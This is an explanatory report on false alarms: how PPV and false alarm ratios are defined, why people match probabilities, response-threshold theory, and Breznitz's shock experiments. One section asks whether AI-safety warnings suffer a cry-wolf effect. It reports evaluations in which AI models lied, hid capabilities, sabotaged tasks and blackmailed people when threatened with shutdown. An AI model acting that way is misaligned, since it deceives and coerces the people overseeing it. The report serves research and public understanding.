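# Alarm reliability, probability matching and warning compliance: the experiments and what they imply for AI safety warnings

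## What alarm reliability means and how responses to alarms are measured

An alarm is a signal, such as a smoke detector's beep or a tornado warning on the radio, that something dangerous may be happening or about to happen. Alarm reliability is the share of alarms that turn out to be true. People who have experienced many false alarms tend to respond to the next one more slowly, or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz, who studied it by threatening volunteers with electric shocks, called it the false alarm effect.

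Researchers in several fields study the effect, but they rarely read one another's work. Engineers and psychologists study operators in control rooms and cockpits, doctors and nurses worry about hospital monitors, and meteorologists worry about storm warnings. More recently, people who work on AI safety have begun to ask whether their own warnings are becoming less effective. People in these fields use the same few terms for different quantities, which causes a good deal of confusion.

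### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

An alarm that monitors for one kind of danger either sounds or stays silent, and the danger is either present or absent, so each occasion has four possible outcomes.

| | Danger present | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm sounds** | hit (a) | false alarm (b) |
| **Alarm silent** | miss (c) | correct rejection (d) |

The letters stand for how often each outcome occurs over a long run of occasions. The base rate is how often the danger occurs, with or without an alarm, and equals (a + c) divided by the total.

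The rates calculated within each column describe the device. The hit rate is the share of real dangers for which the alarm sounds, a/(a + c). The false alarm rate is the share of safe occasions on which it sounds, b/(b + d).

Dividing along the rows shows how likely danger is for someone who knows only whether the alarm has sounded. The positive predictive value (PPV), a/(a + b), is the probability that the danger is real given that the alarm has sounded. The negative predictive value (NPV), d/(c + d), is the probability that there is no danger given that the alarm is silent. In the experiments with operators, "alarm reliability" means the PPV.

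Most of the research focuses on the row quantities, PPV and NPV, because operators can get a fair picture of them from working with an alarm, but not of its hit rate and false alarm rate, as Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) explain in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. An operator who sees a red light wants to know how likely it is that this warning is correct, and she cannot work that out from the hit rate alone.

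### Why a good detector of rare events gives mostly false alarms

The two kinds of quantity are connected through the base rate:

PPV = (hit rate × base rate) / [hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of all occasions that produce a true alarm. The denominator adds the share that produce a false alarm. When danger is rare, 1 − base rate is close to one, so even a modest false alarm rate produces many false alarms.

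The alarm that Manzey and colleagues built for their laboratory experiments shows how much this matters. Their volunteers ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm checked containers of the finished product. It had a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.4 throughout. What the experimenters changed from group to group was the proportion of containers that were actually bad. For three of their five base rates, here is what the alarm does with 1,000 containers:

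| Base rate | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct rejections | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 380 | 10 | 570 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 33% | 264 | 268 | 66 | 402 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 81% | 648 | 76 | 162 | 114 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

In the first row, 50 containers are bad. The alarm catches 40 of them and misses 10. It also flags 380 of the 950 good containers. The red light therefore comes on 420 times, and the PPV is 40/420, or about 0.1. In the last row, the same device with the same error rates is right nine times out of ten when the light comes on. But its NPV is below 0.5, because so many containers are bad that most of the ones it doesn't flag are bad too. When the base rate changes and the device's error rates stay the same, PPV and NPV move in opposite directions.

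When dangers are rare, improving a detector raises its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its alarms that signal a real danger, less than one would expect. Suppose a danger arises on 100 occasions in 100,000, and a detector catches 99% of dangers and sounds on only 1% of safe occasions. It will produce 99 hits and 999 false alarms, for a PPV of 9%. To reach a PPV of one half with the same hit rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note that even very sensitive real detectors with very strict thresholds for sounding often have a low PPV, because the dangers they are built to detect are usually so improbable.

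A stricter threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses, and in a hospital a miss can kill, so many designers do not choose strict thresholds. *Nurses’ reactions to alarms in a neonatal intensive care unit* (Bitan, Meyer and colleagues, 2004) notes that manufacturers tend to build monitors that sound even when the chance of an emergency is small. It cites a count from 1986 in which 8 out of 1,455 alarms in an intensive care unit pointed to a real danger to the patient, a PPV of about 0.55%.

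They also cite two counts from children's intensive care units that show a difficulty with the measure itself. In one, 68% of alarms were false, but more than 94% had no clinical significance. The difference is made up of alarms that were correct about the reading but did not matter for the patient. Whether such an alarm counts as true depends on what one takes it to mean, and the PPV can change a great deal as a result. This ambiguity doesn't arise with a container of chemicals, but it does with a storm that passes five miles from the house.

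Because PPV depends on the base rate, the same device can have different PPVs in different places. Medicine uses the same formula but calls the hit rate "sensitivity" and one minus the false alarm rate "specificity". *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide for developers of medical tests, gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Its PPV is 82% where half the patients are ill and 19% where one in twenty is. The guide advises against comparing two tests by their predictive values unless the populations are alike. The same caution applies to comparing alarms and to judging the people behind them, since a run of false alarms may mean that they are incompetent or that they are watching for something rare.

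### Two terms that mislead

"Hit rate" has a technical meaning and an everyday one. In everyday speech, a forecaster with a good hit rate is one whose predictions mostly come true, which corresponds to a high PPV. Suppose an inspector warns of ten bridge failures, six of which happen, and fourteen other bridges fail without warning. Most people would say his hit rate is 60%, but in the technical sense it is 30%, because he caught 6 of the 20 failures. The terms forecasters use are also easy to confuse. Teaching slides on forecast verification from the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (2018) call a/(a + c) the "hit rate" and a/(a + b) the "fraction of hits". In this report, "hit rate" always means the share of real dangers that the alarm catches.

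"False alarm rate" and "false alarm ratio" are also easy to confuse. The rate is the share of safe occasions on which the alarm sounds, b/(b + d). The ratio is the share of warnings that prove false, b/(a + b), which equals 1 minus PPV. For the chemical plant alarm, when 5% of containers are bad, the false alarm rate is 0.4 and the false alarm ratio is about 0.9.

Weather services use the false alarm ratio because it is more practical than the false alarm rate. Computing the rate for tornado warnings would require counting every occasion when no tornado came and nobody issued a warning, and it is not obvious what would count as one occasion.

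Specialists also confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) gave the "false alarm rate" of American tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, but this was the ratio, meaning that about one warning in four came true. In their correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), they also reviewed 26 articles from the American Meteorological Society's journals, published from 2001 to 2007, that used the terms. Ten did not follow the accepted definitions. Outside meteorology, writers on alarms often say that people ignore devices with "high false alarm rates" when the experiments they have in mind varied the PPV. Readers therefore have to check which denominator each figure uses.

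### Compliance and reliance

A person can trust an alarm in two ways. Compliance is taking the action the alarm calls for when it sounds, and reliance is taking no action while it is silent. Joachim Meyer, an Israeli engineering psychologist, suggested in 2001 that these were separate dimensions of trust, and his *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* made the distinction central to a general account of warnings.

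In the chemical plant, a worker complies when he sends a container back for rework after a red light, and relies on the alarm when he lets a container pass after a green one. If he also sends back some containers after a green light, he does not fully rely on the alarm. In principle, compliance should depend on the PPV, which false alarms lower, and reliance on the NPV, which misses lower. Researchers disagree about how far people keep the two responses separate.

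Ignoring an alarm with a PPV of 0.1 may be sensible, since obeying it every time may waste a lot of time. Whether non-compliance is a mistake depends on the time and effort a response takes and what it could prevent.

### What the studies measure

The cry-wolf effect is a weaker or slower response, and "response" has meant quite different things in different laboratories.

In Breznitz's experiments, volunteers expected a shock while the experimenter recorded bodily signs of fear, such as changes in heart rate. These signs are hard to fake, but they don't show whether someone will act on a warning, because people can be frightened and do nothing, or leave while calm.

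Most operator experiments use the response rate, the share of alarms that a person acts on. If a group responds to half of all alarms on average, everybody may be responding to about half of them, or half the group may be responding to every alarm and the other half to none, and only individual data can show which. Researchers call the first pattern probability matching when the share of alarms a person acts on is roughly the share she believes to be true, so that she responds to about 75% of alarms that are 75% reliable. The second pattern is called extreme responding. Manzey and colleagues counted a participant as an extreme responder if she acted on at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90% of them.

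Getty and colleagues instead measured response time. This captures hesitation that a count of responses would miss, since an operator who eventually reacts to every warning can still react too late. Other researchers ask people how much they trust the alarm or how confident they are in a judgement. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, collected subjective confidence alongside response times and people's cutoffs for acting. The behavioural measures showed an effect that was not significant in the subjective ones, which suggests that what people say about an alarm may not reliably indicate how they respond to it.

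The last measure is protective action in the world, such as going down to the basement or leaving a town ahead of a hurricane. It matters most but is the hardest to observe, so researchers often instead ask people what they did or would do.

An observed response rate can be misleading unless it is compared with how often people would act anyway. Bitan and colleagues watched nurses and infants' monitors in Beer Sheva for almost 31 hours. A monitor sounded about 17 times an hour, and the chance that a nurse treated the infant within a minute of an alarm was about 10%. Because nurses also treat infants on a schedule, the researchers compared this with the chance of treatment in any period of the same length. Across all alarms there was little difference, but for the two most common types, treatment became roughly twice as likely after alarms that lasted longer than five seconds. The nurses seem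 to have ignored the brief alarms and worked the longer ones into what they were already doing, which the response rate alone would have made look like neglect.

### Warnings about AI

A misalignment demonstration is a published experiment in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, often under conditions designed to elicit this. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions models that lied, hid what they could do, sabotaged tasks and blackmailed people in simulated scenarios, typically after researchers had given them a goal that then conflicted with new instructions or a threat of shutdown. Sometimes researchers deliberately train a model to behave badly so they can study it. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes the plan behind such work, which is to test the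 parts of a feared scenario in artificial cases first and then move towards realistic ones. The findings reach other researchers, policymakers, journalists and the public, most of whom never see the experimental set-up, and CSIS's primer calls them "easy to misread". Someone who hears that an AI blackmailed an engineer, and then learns that the engineer was fictional, may dismiss the story as a false alarm. Some people in AI safety therefore fear that the field can publish only so many alarming results before outsiders stop listening. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, describes the reaction to such findings up to then as "a collective shrug" and attributes it partly to the contrived settings.

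These audiences may behave as operators do, paying more attention to a new finding when they believe a larger share of earlier warnings were accurate, but there is little direct evidence on this. The vocabulary of alarms also fits AI findings imperfectly. A red light means that something is wrong now, and somebody can open the container and look. A demonstration is usually meant to show only that a system can behave in a certain way under certain conditions, which remains true even if no system in ordinary use ever does so. An audience that takes it as a prediction of imminent harm will still count it as false if the harm doesn't occur. The count of false alarms from hospital monitors likewise depended on what people took the alarm to mean. For AI findings, then, the PPV that could drive a cry-wolf effect is the one the audience perceives, and even an accurate warning can lower it.

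## Theory: when ignoring an alarm is the best choice

### The response threshold

Suppose an alarm sounds, and responding to it costs C. This covers the time and effort, plus whatever the person would otherwise have been doing. If the danger is real, responding prevents a loss L. Someone who responds pays C either way. Someone who ignores the alarm pays nothing when it is false and loses L when it is true, so ignoring costs PPV × L on average. Responding is therefore the better choice when PPV × L is greater than C, or

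PPV > C/L

The ratio C/L is the response threshold. Meteorologists use the same rule to work out what a forecast is worth. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's fable. Six villagers each give up an hour's work at $10 an hour to save three sheep worth $200 each, so C/L is 60/600, or 0.1. The boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and the villagers should keep coming even if close to nine in ten cries are false, though in the fable they give up after two or three.

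L is the loss that responding prevents, which may be much smaller than the damage the danger would do, so a warning that comes too late to act on is not worth obeying, however reliable it is.

In many laboratory tasks, participants gain a point for each right answer and lose a point for each wrong one. Responding is the better choice when the probability that the alarm is true exceeds a/(a + b), where a is the penalty for responding to a false alarm instead of ignoring it, and b is the penalty for ignoring a true alarm instead of responding. For the villagers, a is C and b is L − C, which gives C/L again. When the two penalties are equal, as in these tasks, the threshold is 0.5.

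### Why matching loses

Suppose an alarm has a PPV of 0.75 and both kinds of error are penalized equally. Someone who responds every time is right 75% of the time. A probability matcher responds to 75% of the alarms, but if she can't tell true ones from false ones, the alarms she responds to are no more likely to be true than the ones she ignores. She responds to a true alarm 56.25% of the time (0.75 × 0.75) and ignores a false one 6.25% of the time (0.25 × 0.25), so she is right 62.5% of the time.

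When an alarm's PPV, p, is above one half, always responding is right with probability p, while matching is right with probability p² + (1 − p)². The difference, (1 − p)(2p − 1), is largest at p = 0.75, so matchers lose most when three in four alarms are correct.

If she responds to a share r of alarms chosen at random, she is right with probability rp + (1 − r)(1 − p). This is a straight line in r, so she does best by responding to all the alarms or to none. The same holds when the penalties are unequal. Under this theory, anyone who has only the alarm to go on should choose one of these extremes, even though doing so can look like blind obedience or negligence. Matching can make sense for someone who can check which alarms are true before she acts.

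### Unequal stakes

Suppose that about 25 of every 100 alarms are real (a PPV of 0.25), and that responding costs 1 but prevents a loss of 100 when the alarm is real.

| Alarms answered | Cost of responding | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25, chosen at random | 25 | 1,875 | 1,900 |
| None | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The threshold is 0.01, and the alarm's reliability is far above it. Responding at a rate equal to the alarm's reliability costs 19 times as much as responding every time. If each response cost 40 instead of 1, the threshold would be 0.4. Responding to every alarm would then cost 4,000, and ignoring them all would be the best choice. The alarm's record is the same in both cases, so a poor record does not by itself justify ignoring a warning.

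The intensive care unit in the 1986 count is a harder case, because staff there would have had to respond about 180 times for each real danger. That is worth doing if the burden of one response, including the care other patients miss in the meantime, is less than about 1/180 of the harm prevented by responding to a real danger.

People also tend to read too much into a short run of false alarms. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a story posted on an online forum, the villagers find no wolf and conclude that the boy's probabilities are wrong. But even if 5% is exactly right, there is about a 60% chance that ten such warnings in a row will all be false alarms. Ten false alarms are therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of his estimates, and if the villagers' threshold for responding is below 5%, they should still respond.

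### Why people match anyway

Psychologists have studied probability matching since the 1950s, mostly with tasks unrelated to alarms. A participant repeatedly guesses which of two lights will come on, or which of two colours a die will show, and one outcome is more common. The best strategy is to guess the more common outcome every time, which researchers call maximising. Many adults instead match, guessing each outcome about as often as it occurs. The psychologist James Bliss later found that operators' response rates similarly followed the reliability of their alarms.

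One explanation for probability matching is that people don't believe the sequence is random. If they found a pattern, they could be right every time, and they would then guess each colour as often as it came up. Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, tested this with 120 students and a bag of marbles, three-quarters of them green. Half the students watched 40 draws one at a time, while the others heard only the totals. For the next 20 draws, half guessed marble by marble and the rest said how many times they would guess each colour. Students who received totals and gave totals had no way to find a pattern or use one, yet they matched as much as the others. Of the 102 students in the analysis, 46 matched exactly and 14 maximised.

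Koehler and James think matching is a mental shortcut in which people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. Asked how often to guess green, they work out how often green will come up and give that number. When the students later saw both strategies described, 50 of the 102 ranked maximising as the better one, including 18 of the 46 who had matched exactly. It seems the better strategy had not occurred to many of them.

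Pattern search is still a possible explanation. Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, fitted a learning model to the choices of 84 young adults and estimated that 85% of them were looking for patterns. They estimated that this lowered performance by only 6%, compared with 19% for exploration (trying the less rewarding option in case there is something to learn) and 13% for recency (giving too much weight to the latest outcomes). These estimates depend on the model being roughly right. Recency would matter for alarms, because a person who goes by the last few outcomes will respond less after a run of false alarms, even if she has a long record of true ones.

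Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, gave very similar tasks to adults and Guinea baboons. The baboons tended to maximise. The people matched or nearly matched when choosing between two shapes, but moved closer to maximising when there were three. Saldana and colleagues argue that people search for patterns when searching is easy and give up when a third option makes it hard. They accept that this explanation does not fit the results with marble totals, and mention that matching may have several causes.

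Matching may also be left over from foraging, where it often works well. Ellerby and Tunney (2019), in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe two patches of forest, one producing seven items of food a day and the other three. A forager can visit one patch a day, and uncollected food builds up. The richer patch is the better choice for the first two days, but by the third the poorer one has nine items waiting, against seven in the richer, so she should switch. If she can take at most ten items a day, the best schedule settles into seven visits to the richer patch for every three to the poorer. Competition can also favour matching, since a poor patch that nobody else visits may yield more than a crowded rich one. *Competitive Search with a Faulty Satnav (GPS)* (2026) analyses a game in which competing searchers have an unreliable satnav, and finds that matching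 its reliability is an equilibrium, meaning that no searcher gains by changing strategy alone.

Alarms generally lack the feature that makes this habit pay. Ignoring today's smoke alarm does not make tomorrow's more likely to be true.

### What reduces matching

A hint about the better strategy improves people's choices sooner than feedback does. In *Probability matching in risky choice*, Newell, Koehler and colleagues (2012) had students bet on a ten-sided die with seven sides of one colour and three of another. As a hint, some students first read descriptions of the two strategies and said which would earn more. Some saw the result of each roll. In an experiment with 300 rolls, students who got the hint chose the likelier colour on 83% of the first 50 rolls, against 77% for the rest. By the last 50 rolls the hint no longer made a significant difference, but students who saw the results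 chose the likelier colour 87% of the time, against 78% for those who didn't. An experiment with only 50 rolls found no significant effect of feedback.

This is odd, because the students already knew what was on the die, so the feedback gave them no useful information. Newell and colleagues think that feedback gradually corrects people's misconceptions about the task.

Practice can reduce probability matching even without a hint. In Saldana and colleagues' experiments, people began by choosing the likelier shape about 70% of the time, which matched how often it was correct. About halfway through 240 trials, they were choosing it significantly more often. In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy combined practice with incentives and feedback. Participants moved towards maximising when they could compare their results with those of an optimal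 strategy, but it took many hundreds of trials before most of them were maximising.

The evidence on the effect of payment is weaker. Koehler and James paid students 50 cents for each correct guess, then ran a nearly identical study with imaginary payment. With real money, 46 of 102 students matched exactly and 14 maximised. With imaginary money, 46 of 121 matched exactly and 11 maximised. The second study also told students exactly what was in the bag, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of payment. In the forecasting experiment of *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024), matching appeared under every pay scheme, and average behaviour fell between pure matching and the best strategy.

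An operator with a busy console might receive several hundred alarms in a few days, while a household that gets two tornado warnings a year will never get that many and often won't find out how close the tornado came.

### Models in which false alarms lower compliance

The response threshold is a rule for how listeners should behave, but forecasters have to deal with how people actually behave. Several researchers have built models in which false alarms make people less willing to act.

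Roulston and Smith assume that people act on a warning with probability q, which depends on how readily forecasters warn. If forecasters issue a warning whenever the chance of danger is above p_w, then q = p_w^λ. The exponent λ is the strength of the cry-wolf effect, and when λ is zero, everyone complies. For a given λ, compliance depends only on the current threshold and not on past warnings, as if people had already adjusted to that threshold.

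In the simplest case, λ is 1, all forecast probabilities are equally common, and responding costs almost nothing. Warnings then cover a share 1 − p_w² of the expected losses, and people heed a share p_w of the warnings, so the warnings prevent p_w(1 − p_w²) of the losses. The prevented share is greatest when the warning threshold p_w is 1/√3, or about 58%. Forecasters who warn at 10% cover 99% of the losses but prevent only about 10%, because people heed only 10% of the warnings. At 58%, they prevent about 38%. The British Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

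This argument for warning less often is much weaker for rare events. When confident forecasts are scarce and people are very intolerant of false alarms, choosing the best threshold reduces total costs by less than 5%, because such people respond only to near-certain warnings, which they seldom receive. Roulston and Smith did not measure λ, and they say that the relationship between warning policy and compliance is poorly understood.

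*Socio-meteorology* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2021) simulates 1,000 years of floods in a community that remembers past floods and warnings. The community's trust in the warning system rises by a fixed amount after each correct warning, falls by a fixed amount after each false alarm or missed flood, and stays the same in quiet years. Its preparedness is an average of this trust and its memory of past floods, which fades. In one run, a string of false alarms around year 430 lowered trust so much that a severe flood in year 452 did more damage than in a version of the model without trust, although the warning was accurate. Even when protective action costs nothing, forecasters in this model do best with a fairly high warning threshold. The choice of threshold matters more where floods are rare, because there are fewer chances to regain trust.

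The fixed steps are a strong assumption. If all the steps are the same size and no floods go unwarned, trust tends to rise only when more than half the warnings are true, however little it costs to respond. In another version, a false alarm lowers trust eight times as much as a correct warning raises it, so the PPV would have to exceed about 0.89 for trust to rise. A community that followed the C/L rule would not behave this way. Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that data do not fully support how they model trust.

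*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) describes a game between an authority and an evacuee. The authority receives an imperfect signal of danger and decides whether to order an evacuation, and the evacuee decides whether to obey. Trust does not wear away in this game, because the evacuee knows how accurate the signal is and what the authority stands to gain or lose, and works out from this how much weight to give an order.

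When an evacuation costs the evacuee relatively more than it costs the authority, the authority may want her to leave even if its signal shows no threat, while she would want to leave only if the signal showed one. The authority sometimes orders an evacuation even when it sees no threat, and she, knowing this, obeys only some of the time. When she receives an order, the probability she assigns to the danger exactly equals her response threshold, so she does equally well by leaving or staying. This is not probability matching, because how often she obeys depends on the authority's costs, though an observer would see partial compliance in both cases.

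The dollar values that Rigos and colleagues use to illustrate the effect don't produce it, but the general result doesn't depend on them. In their example, the evacuee should leave if the chance of danger is above about 1.3 in 10,000. The base rate is 5 in 10,000, so she should leave on any order, even an uninformative one. In the game, a more accurate detector can restore full compliance, because an authority that can rely on its detector has no reason to order people out when the signal shows no threat. Making orders more expensive to issue can also restore it, but that wastes resources.

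## Threat-of-shock experiments: Breznitz and the false alarm effect

Sawada and colleagues' flood model assumes that a false alarm reduces trust. Breznitz tested this by threatening people with electric shocks, cancelling some of the threats, and recording how frightened people were of the next one. He was publishing on false alarms by 1967. In the early 1970s he wrote research reports for the Ford Foundation and the US Army, and he brought the work together in a book, *Cry Wolf* (1984).

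Breznitz's basic experiments tested whether a person who has just had one threat cancelled is less afraid of the next. Major and Atwood (2013), in *Understanding the influence of the "cry wolf hypothesis" and "false alarm effect"*, note that writers on disasters often use his term, the false alarm effect, interchangeably with "cry wolf hypothesis". This makes it easy to cite Breznitz for claims about storms and evacuations that go beyond those experiments.

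His findings have also circulated with few numbers. The figures are in the book and the Army reports, while the abstracts of the book's chapters mostly cover what he varied and why. Some later writers cite him second-hand. For example, the UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing note *False alarms and near misses* (2023) cites the book once directly and once through a 2014 study of warning fatigue among Australians facing bushfires.

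### The procedure

The basic experiment has five steps.

1. The experimenter attaches sensors to the participant and records her resting state.
2. He tells her that she will receive an electric shock after a set time, and she waits.
3. Before the time is up, he tells her that the shock is not coming.
4. He announces another, similar shock and records her fear while she waits for it.
5. He compares her fear with that of people who faced the same threat without having had an earlier one cancelled.

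*Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock* (Hess and Breznitz, 1971) shows the method most clearly, although its experiment involved no cancelled shocks. Hess and Breznitz tested 96 Israeli recruits, all strong candidates for pilot training. Each sat alone in a soundproof room, wearing earphones and facing a clock. A sensor on one thumb measured heart rate, and electrodes on the back of the same hand could deliver a shock of about 100 volts for about a thousandth of a second. After two minutes of baseline recording, the recruits learned that they would get a strong shock in exactly six minutes.

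Among the 48 recruits who did nothing but wait, heart rate followed a U-shaped curve, rising at the announcement, falling gradually, and rising again as the shock approached. Breznitz had seen the same curve in the 1960s, but only when people had nothing to do while they waited.

The other 48 recruits took a visual search test from the fourth minute, believing that it counted towards their selection as pilots. The test ended 30 seconds before the shock was due, and their heart rates then fell. Only 8 of these 48 had a faster heart rate in the last ten seconds than just before the final 30 seconds began, compared with 36 of the 48 who only waited. Hess and Breznitz guessed that while a person is relaxing, even a danger still to come looks less threatening.

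### Relief, leftover anxiety and habituation

That guess suggests another explanation for the false alarm effect. Hearing that a shock is not coming also ends a period of stress, so someone who shows little fear of the next threat may be relieved and still believe the threat completely.

Timing can help separate relief from disbelief. In a master's thesis that Hess and Breznitz cite, the stressful test ended 60 seconds before the shock instead of 30, and heart rates fell, then rose again within the minute. If relief at a cancelled shock fades as quickly, it should be gone well before a wait of several minutes ends. Any difference that remains late in the wait is then more likely to come from lost credibility.

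Anxiety left over from the cancelled threat would work in the opposite direction. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, laboratory work suggested that anxiety about an unavoidable shock persists even after people learn that it was a false alarm. In Hawaii in 2018, residents received a false warning of a missile attack and waited 38 minutes for the all-clear. The University of California, Irvine's UCI News reports that anxiety expressed on Twitter rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes during the wait and persisted after officials corrected the error. A participant who is still anxious when the next threat arrives will look more frightened by it than she is, which could hide part of the false alarm effect.

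People may also get used to threats. Seal, in *Psychophysiological Correlates of Coping and Cognitive Styles in Children*, found that children's background skin conductance returned towards its resting level over successive threats of shock. Fear could therefore be lower at the next threat even if the experimenter had never cancelled one.

This makes it hard to choose a control group. People who hear only one threat have had no chance to get used to threats, so comparing them with the false alarm group mixes habituation with lost credibility. People who hear two threats and receive the first shock have had the same practice, but they now know what the shock feels like. If it was milder than they had imagined, their fear will fall too and the comparison will understate the false alarm effect, while a shock worse than they had imagined will make the comparison overstate it. Ideally, an experimenter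 would use both control groups and check whether the two comparisons agree.

### Heart rate, skin conductance and self-report

Bodily measures of fear do not always agree with one another or with people's own ratings. In *The influence of warning signal timing and cognitive preparation*, 36 paid volunteers each received shocks after warnings of 5, 30, 60 and 180 seconds. Heart rate was highest with the 30-second warning. Changes in skin resistance, which falls as people sweat, were greater with the 60- and 180-second warnings, and so were the volunteers' ratings of their anxiety and pain.

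The heart may also slow under threat. Early experimenters disagreed about whether heart rate rises or falls when people wait anxiously for something unpleasant. Freezing, a defensive reaction in which the body goes rigid and the heart slows, may explain some of the disagreement. Gladwin and colleagues (2016) studied freezing with a shooting task in which participants were either helpless or able to respond to a possible attack, and some attacks brought an electric shock. They measured heart rate and body sway while participants waited, and concluded that freezing is a state of active preparation to fight or flee.

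This matters for false alarm experiments that let participants protect themselves, because a slower heart might mean that a participant no longer believes the threat, or that she is getting ready to act on it. Hess and Breznitz also knew that the heart slows in the last two or three seconds before a predictable shock, but they could not measure this because their recorder could not time individual beats.

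Researchers now tend to combine several measures. Koppold (2026), in *How Temporal Predictability of Threat and Action Preparation Affect Defensive Freezing*, tested 235 people and recorded their body sway, heart rate, skin conductance, startle responses, task performance and self-reported feelings. A drop in heart rate after a cancelled threat would be stronger evidence of reduced fear if skin conductance and startle also fell.

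### Why a cancelled threat costs credibility

Breznitz's explanation is that a warning depends on its credibility, which each false alarm reduces. False alarms do harm only because people remember them. He even called them offensive weapons, because a few are enough to make a later danger more surprising. This holds both for what he called naive dangers, such as floods, which occur regardless of the defender's state of mind, and for cynical dangers, such as an enemy army that can set off false alarms on purpose before it attacks.

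A simple calculation shows how one cancellation could have a large effect. Suppose a participant thinks there is an 80% chance that the experimenter is sincere and a 20% chance that he is bluffing and will never deliver a shock. He announces a 90% chance of a shock, which is accurate if he is sincere, so she should put the real chance at 72% (0.8 × 0.9). Then he cancels. Beforehand, there was an 8% chance that he was sincere and would cancel (0.8 × 0.1), and a 20% chance that he was bluffing. She should now think there is only a 29% chance that he is sincere (0.08 / 0.28), and if he makes the same announcement again, she should put the chance of a shock at 26%.

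| Chance of shock he announces | Chance she expects at first | Chance she expects after one cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 26% |
| 50% | 40% | 33% |

If he had announced a 50% chance instead, a cancellation would have been much less surprising, and her expectation would have fallen only from 40% to 33%. On this reasoning, confident warnings lose more credibility when they prove false, and a vaguer warning may even end up more frightening than a confident one. Breznitz examined how the false alarm effect depends on the probability of the threat in a 1974 report for the US Army and a chapter of *Cry Wolf*. The figures in the table are illustrative and do not come from his data.

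The false alarm effect may also depend on how close the danger seemed when the experimenter cancelled it, and Breznitz compared early with late cancellation in a 1973 report. If lost credibility explains the effect, a late cancellation should make it larger. Some of his experiments used a sequence of warnings, A, B and C, as the shock drew nearer. A participant whose threat is cancelled during Warning C has learned that all three warnings can be false, whereas cancellation during Warning A shows only that the first can be. She has also reached the part of the U-shaped curve where fear is rising again.

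Outside the laboratory, a close call may make people take the next threat more seriously. A hurricane that turns away at the last moment was still a real hurricane. A cancelled shock gives no such evidence that the danger was real, because the experimenter controls the shock and can cancel it at any time.

The Army reports on cancellation and probability both concern a "second similar threat". On Breznitz's account, similarity matters because a false alarm reduces trust in a new warning only if the person sees the two warnings as the same kind. An experiment in which the same experimenter announces nearly the same shock twice in one session favors this carryover, but it cannot show how far distrust would spread to a different danger or source.

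### Protective behaviour

In the simplest version of the experiment, participants can only wait for the shock, so the response threshold from the theory of alarms doesn't apply. Breznitz therefore ran further experiments in which participants could act to protect themselves from the shock.

In a chapter on protective behaviour under time pressure, Breznitz tried to separate the false alarm effect on fear from its effect on protective behaviour. Participants had three minutes, spanning Warnings A, B and C, to protect themselves before the shock. Most of those who did so acted immediately after Warning A began. Breznitz thought the timing of this decision might explain how fear and protective behaviour are related, so in the next experiment he used the instructions to change how long people had to decide.

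That early timing makes the fear readings harder to interpret. Someone who protects herself at the start of Warning A acts before the final rise in fear, so her heart rate in the last minute can't have driven her decision.

Outside the laboratory, too, people can feel fear without acting on it. Nautilus describes the town of Carnation, Washington, where an evacuation siren has repeatedly sounded by mistake. One resident said that if it had gone off that day, she would probably have felt a rush of panic, but would have waited to find out whether it was real. Measuring her heart rate might have revealed no false alarm effect, even though the false alarms had changed what she would do. This is one person's account, but it describes the case that Breznitz was trying to produce.

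*Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* reports a field experiment with real weather warnings, in which people took more protective action when the warning came closer to the event. The researchers suggest that fear of an imminent threat was an important reason, but they inferred this from behaviour and did not measure bodily signs of fear.

 

### What one cancelled threat can show

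If experimenters randomly assign people to have a threat cancelled or not, any difference in their fear of the next threat must come from the cancellation or from chance. Field studies of warnings can rarely isolate the effect of false alarms in this way, because places with many false alarms also differ from other places in their weather, housing and past disasters.

However, the design tests a very short history of warnings. A participant who has heard one warning and seen it cancelled has experienced an alarm with a PPV of zero. Her reaction doesn't show what she would do after forty warnings, thirty of them true, which is closer to what an operator or a nurse experiences.

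Participants also know they are in a laboratory, so they can reasonably assume that the shock will not injure them, and they may suspect that psychologists sometimes deceive participants. In the calculation above, most of the fall in expected danger comes from the 20% chance that the experimenter is bluffing. If the participant had put this chance at 1%, one cancelled threat with an announced probability of 90% would have lowered her expectation from about 89% to about 82%. People who trust a weather service not to bluff may therefore lose much less confidence after one false alarm than Breznitz's participants did.

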